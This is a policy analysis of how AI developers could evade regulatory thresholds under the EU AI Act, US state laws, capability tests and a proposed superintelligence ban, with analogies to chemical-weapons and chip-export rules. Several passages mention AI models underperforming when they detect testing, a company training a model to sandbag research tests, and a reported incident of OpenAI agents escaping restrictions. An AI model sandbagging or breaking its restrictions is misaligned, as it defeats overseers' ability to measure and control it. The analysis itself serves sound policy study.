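Annex XIII does not specify how to weight its criteria or how many must favour designation. The final American rule on pistol braces also left out both, but a company that guesses wrong under Annex XIII faces milder consequences. If the Commission designates a model under these criteria, the extra duties apply only once the provider learns of the decision. After six months, the provider may ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

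The first three criteria do little to prevent evasion, because training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of data. A developer who has cut compute has usually cut at least one of the others. The remaining criteria cover things that training compute doesn't measure. Tools and autonomy can make a model much more capable after training, and the European Commission has stated that either can be decisive for models that power AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. A company that lowers its user numbers to evade the criteria loses customers.

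No designation of a model below the threshold had become public by early December 2026. The Commission could enforce the rules on general-purpose models only from 2 August. According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, the scientific panel has 60 members and had held its first meeting by the time enforcement began. The Commission's AI Office sent companies its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests concerned safety and security, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Neither set was about how models are classified.

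The threshold has not changed either. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, mainly to delay its rules on high-risk uses of AI. A legal summary on Mondaq lists no change to Article 51 and notes that the duties for general-purpose models stayed in force. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe the power to change the threshold but don't mention it being used. The Commission has also raised the possibility of adding new thresholds alongside the existing one.

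### What counts towards the total

Recital 111, an explanatory note in the Act, counts all computation meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment. The European Commission expanded this into a detailed list, which it may change as methods develop.

| Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and any other training that changes the model's weights | Tests that only diagnose the model |
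| Generating private synthetic data, including answers the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training an earlier model whose weights go into the new one | Training the teacher in distillation |
| | Training helper models, such as those that score answers |
| | Experiments that only teach the staff something |

A developer therefore cannot stay under the threshold by calling the last part of pre-training "fine-tuning" or by training in separate stages. If the developer enlarges an older model, the compute used to train that model counts too, though the total will still be lower if this method really takes less compute than training from scratch.

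Developers can still use distillation to stay under the threshold. In the worked example, the developer has to count the compute for all ten attempts at each problem, including the nine it discards, but not the compute used to train the teacher, which would have put the total over the threshold. If a developer distils its own large model, the Commission could argue that the student is a later form of its teacher and shares its classification. The guidelines treat whatever a provider does to a model after the main pre-training run as part of the same model's life, and they list distillation among the techniques that make models hard to separate. That argument would be hard to reconcile with the exclusion of the teacher's compute, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding answer.

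Excluding public synthetic data gives developers a new way to evade the threshold. The Commission excluded this data because it may be indistinguishable from other public data. But a developer that has used 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, including 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> to generate training data, could lower its counted total to 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> by publishing that data. The main drawback is that competitors could train on it too.

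The guidelines also allow a 30% error in a provider's estimate. A provider that reports 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in good faith may have used 1.17 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is 17% over the threshold. But the guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its bit length, so a developer cannot lower the total by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers.

Compute also helps determine which models count as "general-purpose" and so come under the Act's lighter duties on documentation and copyright. The guidelines normally require both more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of training compute and the ability to generate language, or to generate images or video from text, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* stresses that this isn't an absolute rule. A model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP that can only transcribe speech meets both conditions but is exempt because its abilities are too narrow.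 A model below 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP can be covered if it is unusually versatile. The Commission also changed the compute threshold after a public consultation, because the smaller models among its examples came from universities and non-profit groups that it did not mean to regulate.

### Modifying someone else's model

A company that modifies another company's model normally becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission accepts that few companies use that much now. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that many European businesses modify existing models instead of developing their own, and that a small modification should not bring an undue burden.

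If the original model took 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train, another company could use almost a third of that, or nearly 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, to modify it without becoming a provider. A new model trained with that much compute would be well over the threshold.

The rule also leaves a gap just below the threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and an unrelated company adds 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup>, or 32.5% of the original. The total is 1.06 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, but neither company appears to have a duty to notify the Commission, because the first stayed under the threshold and the second is not a provider. A developer could not create this situation by hiring the second company, because work on the provider's behalf counts as the provider's own. The one-third figure is only indicative, so officials could still find that the modification significantly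 changed the model.

If the second company neither knew nor could estimate the original compute, the guidelines would set a much lower limit of a third of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> for any other. This discourages companies from avoiding knowledge of a model's history, but it also burdens those whose suppliers keep the compute figure secret.

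### The Commission's studies of compute, reach and safety tests

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published six studies by outside experts in 2025. Three examine criteria the Commission could use for classification, though none of the six states official policy.

In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) suggest using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and advise against using it to track a particular level of capability. They still consider compute the best proxy for capability available before a model's release, but acknowledge that the link has weakened as developers use more compute for answering queries, synthetic data and self-play, in which a model learns from its own attempts. Frequent updates also make it harder to tell a new model from a new version of an existing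 one. Much of their advice rests on limited public data and informal conversations with company staff, and they say it would probably have been different a year earlier. This is a good reason to put the rules for counting compute in guidelines, which officials can revise much faster than an act of parliament.

Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, propose counting users. They define reach as the number of people who interact with a model directly, excluding those who only see its output, because counting them would include practically every internet user. They are mainly concerned about bias. A chatbot that slants its answers slightly could shift public opinion if millions of people use it, even if it is far from the most capable model. They consider such harms less severe than those from dangerous capabilities, but almost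 certain to be happening already.

Under the proposal, large providers would report each month how many people sent a model more than a set number of requests. Counting these people is fairly easy for a chatbot with registered users, but harder when other companies build the model into their own products, because each company may appear as a single user while serving a million people. Röttger and colleagues would therefore require those companies to report their users too, and accept some double counting. They do not settle how many requests someone must send to count as a user, or whether the Act lets the Commission demand these figures. They also acknowledge that a reach criterion could distract from the most capable models and burden providers of weaker ones.

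A provider could try to split its users among several nearly identical versions of a model to keep each one below the limit. The Commission's broad notion of a model would probably prevent this. The Act's definition of systemic risk is a greater difficulty, because it makes the risk specific to high-impact capabilities, although Recital 111 treats reach as an alternative ground. Röttger and colleagues think the Commission could lawfully consider reach, but a designation based only on reach might be open to challenge.

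In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) proposes combining a capability trigger with safety benchmarks, which test for specific dangers such as help with cyberattacks, because a highly capable model is not always dangerous and a less capable one may be. To limit costs, the most expensive tests would apply only to models that pass a capability threshold or that companies intend for high-risk fields. A dangerous model that scores below the threshold might therefore never take the tests that would expose it, which partly defeats the purpose of adding safety benchmarks. Officials could reduce this problem by setting the threshold well below the level of the best models. Vanschoren also concedes that safety benchmarks are less developed than capability tests, that many cover very narrow behaviour, and that experts may find ways around fixed questions.

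### The state laws and the revenue condition

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or begun training, a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

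| SB 53 | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report with each new frontier model | yes | yes, with more detail on risk |
| Report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | yes | yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | no | yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from using models internally | no | yes |
| Face civil fines of up to $1 million per violation | no | yes |

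New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and now uses the same two thresholds for its main duties, though developers must report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is similar and takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An annual audit costs more than publishing a document, so it gives developers a stronger reason to stay under one of the thresholds.

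The heaviest duties apply only to companies that meet both the compute and the revenue conditions, so a company can avoid them by failing either one. A company with billions of dollars in sales is unlikely to give up most of its revenue to avoid writing a safety framework, so its only realistic option is to use less compute. A laboratory with no product already fails the revenue condition, so it has no need to evade it.

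Such a laboratory can still afford to train a very large model. If an H100 chip runs at half its rated speed, as the European Commission assumes in an example in its guidelines, 10<sup>26</sup> operations take about 56 million chip-hours, which would cost $112 million at $2 an hour. The AI company Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product, enough for more than 25 such training runs. A company in this position would still have to report incidents, but California could not fine it under SB 53 for failing to do so, or require it to publish a safety framework.

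Using the previous year's revenue also delays a company's classification. A company that earned $400 million in 2026 and $4 billion in 2027 would not become a large frontier developer until January 2028.

SB 53 blocks two simple ways of getting under the thresholds. The compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, so a company cannot stay under the compute threshold by stopping the original run at 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and doing the rest as fine-tuning. Affiliates' revenue also counts, so a large company cannot get under the revenue threshold by moving its research into a subsidiary with no sales. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same owner. The revenue of an investor with a minority stake and no control does not count.

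### New York's clause on distilled models

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered any model that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train and cost more than $100 million in compute. It also covered a model distilled from one of those if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million. A "large developer" was a company that had spent more than $100 million in total on training such models, whatever its revenue.

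The distillation clause gave models an alternative way to meet the definition. At the prices assumed above, $5 million buys about 4.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so a distilled model could be covered with about 1/22 of the compute other models needed. The clause might still have missed some important models, such as Meta's Scout, which took roughly 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and would have cost about $4.5 million at those prices. It also didn't cover models distilled from a teacher trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a weakness it shared with Pistillo and Villalobos's first remedy.

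The distillation provision would also have been harder to apply than a count of operations. The law defined distillation to include training a smaller model on a larger model's output. Developers often train on text from the public internet, some of which comes from chatbots, and they cannot always tell which model wrote it or how much compute was used to train that model.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. Amendments in 2026 dropped the clause on distilled models and replaced the spending test with the revenue test. This made the rules for companies more consistent across states, but the New York law no longer covers well-funded laboratories without revenue. The spending test would have covered fewer models as computing became cheaper. For example, at $1.75 per chip-hour, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup>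 operations costs $98 million, which would have put the model outside the law.

### Five cases under the different laws

The table assumes that each company offers its model in the EU and has trained no other large models except where stated.

| Case | EU systemic-risk duties | Heaviest state duties | New York's 2025 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company with $10 billion in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | yes | yes | yes |
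| A laboratory with $3 billion in funding and no revenue trains the same model | yes | no | yes |
| A company with $10 billion in revenue trains a model with 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP that matches the best | yes | no | no |
| The first company spends $10 million distilling its model into one that takes 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | only if its capabilities or impact qualify | for the teacher, not the student | yes |
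| A start-up trains a model with 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | yes, unless it contests successfully | no | no |

The European design is the hardest to evade because officials can designate a model even if it falls below the compute threshold, but they have not publicly used this power yet. If they never do, developers will treat 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP as the real limit. The state laws give officials no comparable power. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can change them.

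State laws work better than the AI Act in one case, where a company keeps its largest model unreleased and uses it to make smaller ones. SB 53 covers a large developer's internal use of frontier models. The AI Act applies to models on the market, but the Commission interprets this to include models used in internal processes that are essential to a product for others. That may cover the unreleased model, but the Commission's guidelines don't give this example.

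Companies can most easily predict whether they are covered under the state laws, because they need only their accounts and compute records. European providers can be reasonably certain above the threshold, but a provider with a capable or popular model below it cannot know whether the Commission will act. The Commission's defenders can reply that this uncertainty discourages providers from aiming just below the threshold, and that later designation does not punish them for the period before it.

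Small firms fare worst under the European threshold. At $2 per chip-hour, 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP costs about $11 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. The start-up may have little revenue and a model far behind the leaders, but it must still prepare evidence and perform the duties until officials exempt it. It would fall below both the compute and revenue thresholds in the states' laws.

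A state could keep that protection and still cover the rich laboratory by letting either revenue above $500 million or spending on frontier training above $100 million satisfy the financial condition. The compute condition would remain, so the start-up would still be exempt, but a laboratory could no longer avoid the duties just because it had no revenue. Legislators would have to update the spending figure as chips became cheaper.

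## Thresholds set by testing what a model can do

A small company with an efficient training method can have low revenue, use little compute and still build a dangerous model. A rule could cover that model by testing what it can do, and could apply to any model that can, for example, guide a novice through making a pathogen. Distillation and better algorithms would not help a developer avoid such a rule, because it would cover a small model with the dangerous skill as readily as a large one. Koessler and colleagues would have a company or regulator first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which abilities could push the risk above that level, and set the threshold at those abilities.

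A test score is still a metric, though, and someone has to choose the conditions in which the model takes the test.

### One model, many scores

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone can download, has a setting for how long it reasons before it answers. Its August 2025 model card gives scores at different settings, with and without tools such as a web browser and a programming environment. The table shows its scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields.

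| Test | Low effort, no tools | High effort, no tools | High effort, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 50.4% | 92.5% | 97.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5.2% | 14.9% | 19.0% |

The weights are the same in all three columns. If a law covered models that scored above 10% on Humanity's Last Exam, a developer who tested this one at low effort could truthfully report that it was exempt.

A test's result also depends on how many attempts it allows. A model that breaks into a certain computer on 5% of its tries has a 92% chance of getting in at least once in 50 independent tries. A test that allows one attempt would rate this model as nearly harmless, even though a criminal could run it many times.

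Exporters of cruise missiles had the same freedom when they could choose the altitude at which they stated range, until the missile regime told governments to assume the most favourable flight. The equivalent for AI would be to test each model with the best prompts, tools and training that anyone could give it. This is harder than calculating the range of a missile with a fixed fuel tank, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model. OpenAI made a serious attempt with gpt-oss. Because outsiders would be able to retrain the model, OpenAI's staff first fine-tuned a copy to be as good as they could make it at biology and hacking. They judged that even this copy fell short of the level at which OpenAI requires stronger safeguards. This was a much better test than running the model as released, but it could only cover the methods the staff knew about in mid-2025.

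### Thresholds that companies write for themselves

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies committed to setting thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. That year, Koessler and colleagues noted that companies were mostly defining these thresholds by capability, and that it was unclear whether the thresholds kept risk to an acceptable level.

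The companies' frameworks generally describe the threshold in words and use tests as evidence. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind relies on a single test to decide whether a model has reached it. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model has "High" capability in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. An internal advisory group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides. Google DeepMind sets alert levels on its tests below the capability it is worried about, so that a high score prompts a closer look.

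The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force at the start of 2026 had a threshold for a model that could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the testing report released with the model in February 2026, shows how the company applied this threshold. Anthropic could easily rule out the ability if a model scored below set levels on its automated tests, but Claude Opus 4.6 had passed most of those levels. In one test, the model had to make a piece of software run faster. It achieved a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental set of tools, more than double its result in the standard setup. Anthropic equated a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours of an expert's work, so the model passed that mark only with the experimental tools.

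The tests were inconclusive, so Anthropic surveyed 16 of its staff. None thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. The company concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. It still published a report, similar to the one that crossing the threshold would have required, on the risk that the model might sabotage its work.

A threshold like this one isn't a number, so a developer can't get under it by slightly lowering a model's score. Its weakness is that all 16 people who decided worked for the company that wanted to release the model. An outsider with the same evidence might have answered differently.

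Companies can also treat a model as over the threshold when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as "High" in biology in August 2025, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. This precaution makes evasion harder because a slightly low score is no longer enough to avoid the classification. It works like the presumption in the AI Act, except that the company applies it to itself and can drop it.

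California's SB 53 gives these frameworks some legal force by requiring large developers to follow what they publish. The framework must explain how the company defines and assesses its capability thresholds, but the company chooses the level. A developer that expects its next model to cross a threshold can therefore lawfully rewrite the threshold first and publish the new version, without making the model less capable.

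### The car that recognised its test

In the laboratory test for exhaust pollution, a car runs on rollers and follows a fixed schedule of speeds. Volkswagen wrote software for its diesel cars that monitored steering, speed, time since the engine started and air pressure. When these matched the test, the software ran the pollution controls fully. On the road it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the nitrogen oxides that US law allowed. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

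Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. In 2014, they reported that one Volkswagen had emitted 15 to 35 times the limit. This was cheating, because American law already prohibited software that switches off pollution controls outside the test, and Volkswagen had hidden its software from regulators. The company pleaded guilty in 2017 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties.

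Carmakers also often evaded tests lawfully. The old European fuel-consumption test gave them much freedom over how they prepared a car, and they learned to use it without needing secret software. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that new cars used about 9% more fuel on the road than in the official test in 2001, and about 42% more in 2015. The European Union has since replaced the test and added road tests for some pollutants.

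AI models can sometimes tell that they are being tested and underperform, so a low score is weaker evidence than a high one.

### Merging many tests into one number

A developer can prepare a model for one test much more easily than for forty. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI introduced in 2025, combines dozens of benchmarks into a single score. It assumes that each model has one level of general capability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and that they are related by this formula:

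expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−a(C − D)</sup>)

Here a measures how steeply scores on that benchmark rise as models improve. If C equals D, the model should score 50%. If a is 0.1 and the model is 10 points above the benchmark's difficulty, it should score 73%. A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known results together. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as results from other models link those tests.

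The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Epoch AI reported in its newsletter of 11 November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, up from the previous best of 169 by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Six days later, it reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record.

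The fit determines the weights in this index, whereas people chose the weights in the indices discussed earlier. Benchmarks on which a model scores in the middle of the range have the most influence, because the curve is almost flat near 0% and 100%, where a large difference in capability hardly changes the score. The makers of the index therefore have to keep adding harder tests as models improve.

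In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed using such an index in regulation. Its *How to pace the US frontier* would require leading companies to spend a minimum share of their compute on serving outside customers, perhaps 70%, and another share on safety research whose results and code they publish, perhaps 25%. That would leave 5% for making models more capable. The government would measure the companies' best models, including unreleased ones, and adjust the minimum shares according to how fast capability was growing. If it adjusted them in small steps, a company would gain little from lowering its score by a point or two, because there would be no single threshold to stay under.

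Companies could evade the limits on these shares. A company could have an outside firm use its models to generate training data and then buy the data back, so that the work counted as serving a customer. AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. Research done under the safety share has to be public because a regulator could hardly tell safety research from capability research. A company that labeled capability research as safety research would then pay for all of it and have to give its competitors the results.

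### A low index with one dangerous skill

The index estimates general capability, so a developer could keep it low while making a model very good at one thing. Suppose the index used ten benchmarks, each with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 140 would score 27% on each. If a developer then trained it in virology, which one of the benchmarks tests, its score on that benchmark might rise to 95%. A general model would need a capability of about 179 to do that well. But the specialist's average over the ten benchmarks would be only 34%, and the best fit (by least squares) would give it an index of 143. A rule that applied from 150 would not cover the model. If none of the benchmarks tested virology, the index would not change.

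Some specialised models would have no score on an index made from mathematics and programming tests, because they cannot take those tests. One example is a model trained on DNA, which researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used in 2025 to design working viruses that infect bacteria. These viruses are harmless to people, and the researchers had excluded viruses that infect humans from the model's training data.

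The case for a general index is that skills usually come together. A model that can plan a cyberattack tends to be good at ordinary programming, and one that can guide a novice through laboratory work needs broad knowledge and sound reasoning. The correlation is strong among existing models, but their developers wanted them to be good at everything. A developer with a reason to keep the index low would aim for an exception, a model with a dangerous skill but a low general score.

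AI Futures Project suggests concentrating the measure on risky abilities, such as automating AI research, and including private benchmarks so that companies can't prepare for them. A company could still train its AI to do badly on purpose in tests of AI research. AI Futures Project argues that auditors could probably catch this by fine-tuning the model on research tasks to see whether the ability returns, and by using automated auditors to look for signs of such training in the company's work. However, concentrating on AI research would not cover the virology model. A regulator would need a separate limit on each dangerous skill alongside the index, so that exceeding any one limit would be enough for a model to be covered.

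The same proposal includes an option with no capability test. Companies could use a model to help with AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. A date is easier to check than a score, and a developer can't change it by testing the model at low effort. But companies update their models continually, so the rule would have to specify whether another round of fine-tuning restarts the nine months. Auditors would also have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research.

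In the long run, the group would prefer to limit risk itself, for example to a 1% chance per month of an existential catastrophe from each company. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the risk, and the government would average their estimates. This would reward a company for using a safer but less efficient design, which no capability threshold does. The group concedes that companies would pressure the assessors to find their models safe, and that a government could use such subjective judgements to punish a company it disliked.

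### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill in the US Congress, would write dangerous capabilities into criminal law without setting scores for most of them. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026. It was still in committee in November, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide). The Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) said it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress.

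The bill defines superintelligence as any system that either outperforms human thinking in most domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out an attack that destroyed humanity or stripped it of power (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The sponsors had started with a broader definition. An early September summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Including modifiable systems would have addressed cases where a developer tests a model before adding the last round of training or the best tools.

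The bill also sets a compute threshold. Work on systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations would stop immediately, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. After that, companies would need a charter to build or sell such systems.

The most far-reaching definition covers any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, the first of which is the ability to automate AI research and development or "greatly accelerate" it. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the others include the ability to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. Because the definition is disjunctive, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed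 even one of the six.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the list covers systems already in use, citing the sponsors' own words. The sponsors wrote in their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, that AI models can get round restrictions to hack into computers, which is another listed trait, and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason also cites an estimate by METR, a group that tests AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI used in research. Whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research is debatable, but a system that automates research meets the definition regardless of how much it accelerates it.

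The bill's wording makes this objection hard to answer, but the sponsors may not want to answer it. Casar said in the press release that the bill would "immediately halt other dangerous AI capabilities", and gave AI that develops new AI as an example, so covering the strongest current systems looks like part of the purpose. Casar also said that the bill would not pause all AI, and Tom's Guide reads it as leaving many existing chatbots alone. Whether it would leave them alone depends on how courts would interpret the weaker traits. One of these, the capacity to deceive humans, has no minimum level as Roll Call reports it, and almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie if asked.

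The sponsors' argument for acting now rests partly on the companies' own frameworks. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, notes that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to stop or pause development if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards, and argues that none has taken meaningful steps to honour this. The sponsors also cite a July 2026 incident in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet by themselves and coordinated to break their restrictions, which the company took nearly two weeks to discover. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that also wants limits on superintelligence, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach".

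A developer would find this list very hard to design around, because it would have to remove every listed trait and would have no numerical limit to stay just below. The drawback is the kind of uncertainty that defeated the rule on pistol braces. Violations could bring prison terms of up to 20 years, and Reason notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A developer and a prosecutor could test the same model at different settings, as with gpt-oss, and disagree in good faith about whether it had a trait. The new department could reduce this problem by specifying tests and conditions, but developers would then know what to aim below.

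Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, and hopes some Republicans would support it. Its drafters would have to define the term, which the September bill uses once without defining it.

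## Definitions by purpose, use or owner

A legal definition can depend on who supplies or uses a thing, or for what purpose, rather than on a property of the thing. Missile range, total compute and benchmark scores are examples of such properties. The Chemical Weapons Convention's definition depends on what someone wants a chemical for. A US rule of November 2026 on rented AI chips depends on who will use the chips and through whose data centre. Other proposals would regulate AI companies above a certain size, regardless of their models' properties. Definitions by purpose or use are process-based, and definitions by owner or developer are entity-based.

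Lowering a product's specifications doesn't take it outside a definition based on purpose, use or owner. Someone who wants to keep the capability has to change the purpose, the customer or the company. If the change is real, it may remove much of the danger. If it exists only on paper, it usually involves a false statement, so what would be evasion under a numerical threshold becomes cheating. Officials can punish cheating, but they have to find and prove it, and they can't learn what a buyer intends from a data sheet.

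### Any toxic chemical, unless its purpose is allowed

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997 and has 193 member states. It bans making, stockpiling and using chemical weapons. Article II defines these weapons by what lawyers call the general purpose criterion: a toxic chemical, or an ingredient for making one, is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. The permitted purposes are peaceful work (such as industry, farming and medicine), protection against chemical weapons, military uses that don't depend on toxicity, and law enforcement.

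The type and quantity of the chemical must also fit the stated purpose. A laboratory that tests gas masks can justify a few grams of the nerve agent sarin, but not a tonne. This condition lets inspectors judge intent by identifying and weighing the chemical.

Chlorine shows why the drafters didn't rely on a list or a toxicity limit. The convention's lists leave it out because waterworks everywhere use it, and a ban on chlorine itself would have stopped water treatment. But a cylinder of chlorine dropped on a block of flats is a chemical weapon. Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty's inspections, concluded in 2023 that the Syrian air force had killed 43 people this way in Douma in 2018. A ban limited to listed chemicals would not have covered that attack.

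The convention does have lists of chemicals, called schedules, but it uses them to determine what governments must declare and what inspectors routinely check. Schedule 1 contains chemicals, such as sarin and mustard gas, that have few uses except as weapons. A country may hold no more than one tonne of these in total and must declare the facilities that make them. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses in bulk, and a plant has to declare them only if it makes more than 30 tonnes a year.

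### Novichok and the gap in the lists

The schedules describe many chemicals as families, and a chemist can evade them by designing a molecule outside a family, much as a chip designer can evade a threshold by staying below it. The entry for sarin and its relatives covers molecules with up to ten carbon atoms in one part, so a version with eleven is not on the list. The Novichok nerve agents, which Soviet chemists developed in the 1970s and 1980s, have a nitrogen-containing group where the sarin family has an oxygen-linked one, which put them outside the schedules. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet programme, revealed its existence in the early 1990s and published the structures in 2008.

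In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok agent against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter. Both survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died in July after handling a discarded perfume bottle that contained the agent. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. The agent was not listed in the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, but that gave nobody a legal defence because the general purpose criterion already covered it.

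The gap made such agents harder to find before anyone used them. A laboratory that held a small amount for research on protection didn't have to declare it as a Schedule 1 chemical, and the one-tonne ceiling didn't apply. Inspectors who visit ordinary chemical plants check for undeclared production of Schedule 1 chemicals, but Novichok wasn't on Schedule 1. In September 2017, the OPCW announced that Russia had destroyed all of its declared stock, almost 40,000 tonnes. That stock included no Novichok. A government that kept any as a weapon would have been cheating, because the duty to declare weapons follows the general purpose criterion, but routine declarations and inspections gave little chance of discovering it.

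Member states agreed in November 2019 to add Novichok agents to Schedule 1, 20 months after the Salisbury attack. Governments had been reluctant to act earlier partly because others could learn from a precise entry what to make. The change, the first to the schedules since the treaty was written, took effect in June 2020. About ten weeks later, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The general purpose criterion covered the poison, which the OPCW reported closely resembled chemicals in two of the new entries but was not itself on the list.

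A purpose-based definition can still have loopholes in its list of permitted purposes. In 2002, Russian forces ended a hostage crisis in a Moscow theatre by pumping in an anaesthetic gas, which killed more than 120 hostages. The Chemical Weapons Convention permits law enforcement as a purpose, so it was arguable whether such an operation was legal. Its members voted only in 2021 that spraying such drugs on people is inconsistent with law enforcement, a delay of 19 years, which is longer than any in the chip rules.

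### Chips that Chinese companies rent

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009 and 2014 that renting out computing capacity was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). From 2023, exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world for a company headquartered in China. But Chinese companies could rent time on the same chips in countries such as Malaysia, which became a leading importer of them. Nobody had to redesign the chips, because the customers got the computation without receiving the hardware. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used.

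BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, makes the licence requirement depend on who uses the computing power. A seller needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to certain companies. Those companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent (the company at the top of the ownership chain) in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

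The rule is about use, but it still includes a limit on aggregate TPP, the sum of the chips' processing scores. National Law Review (2026) calculates that 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips exceed the limit, as do five racks of a newer model. A useful amount of computing power is still available below the limit. At the rate DeepSeek reported for training its V3 model, 757 chips of that speed would finish the same job in about five months.

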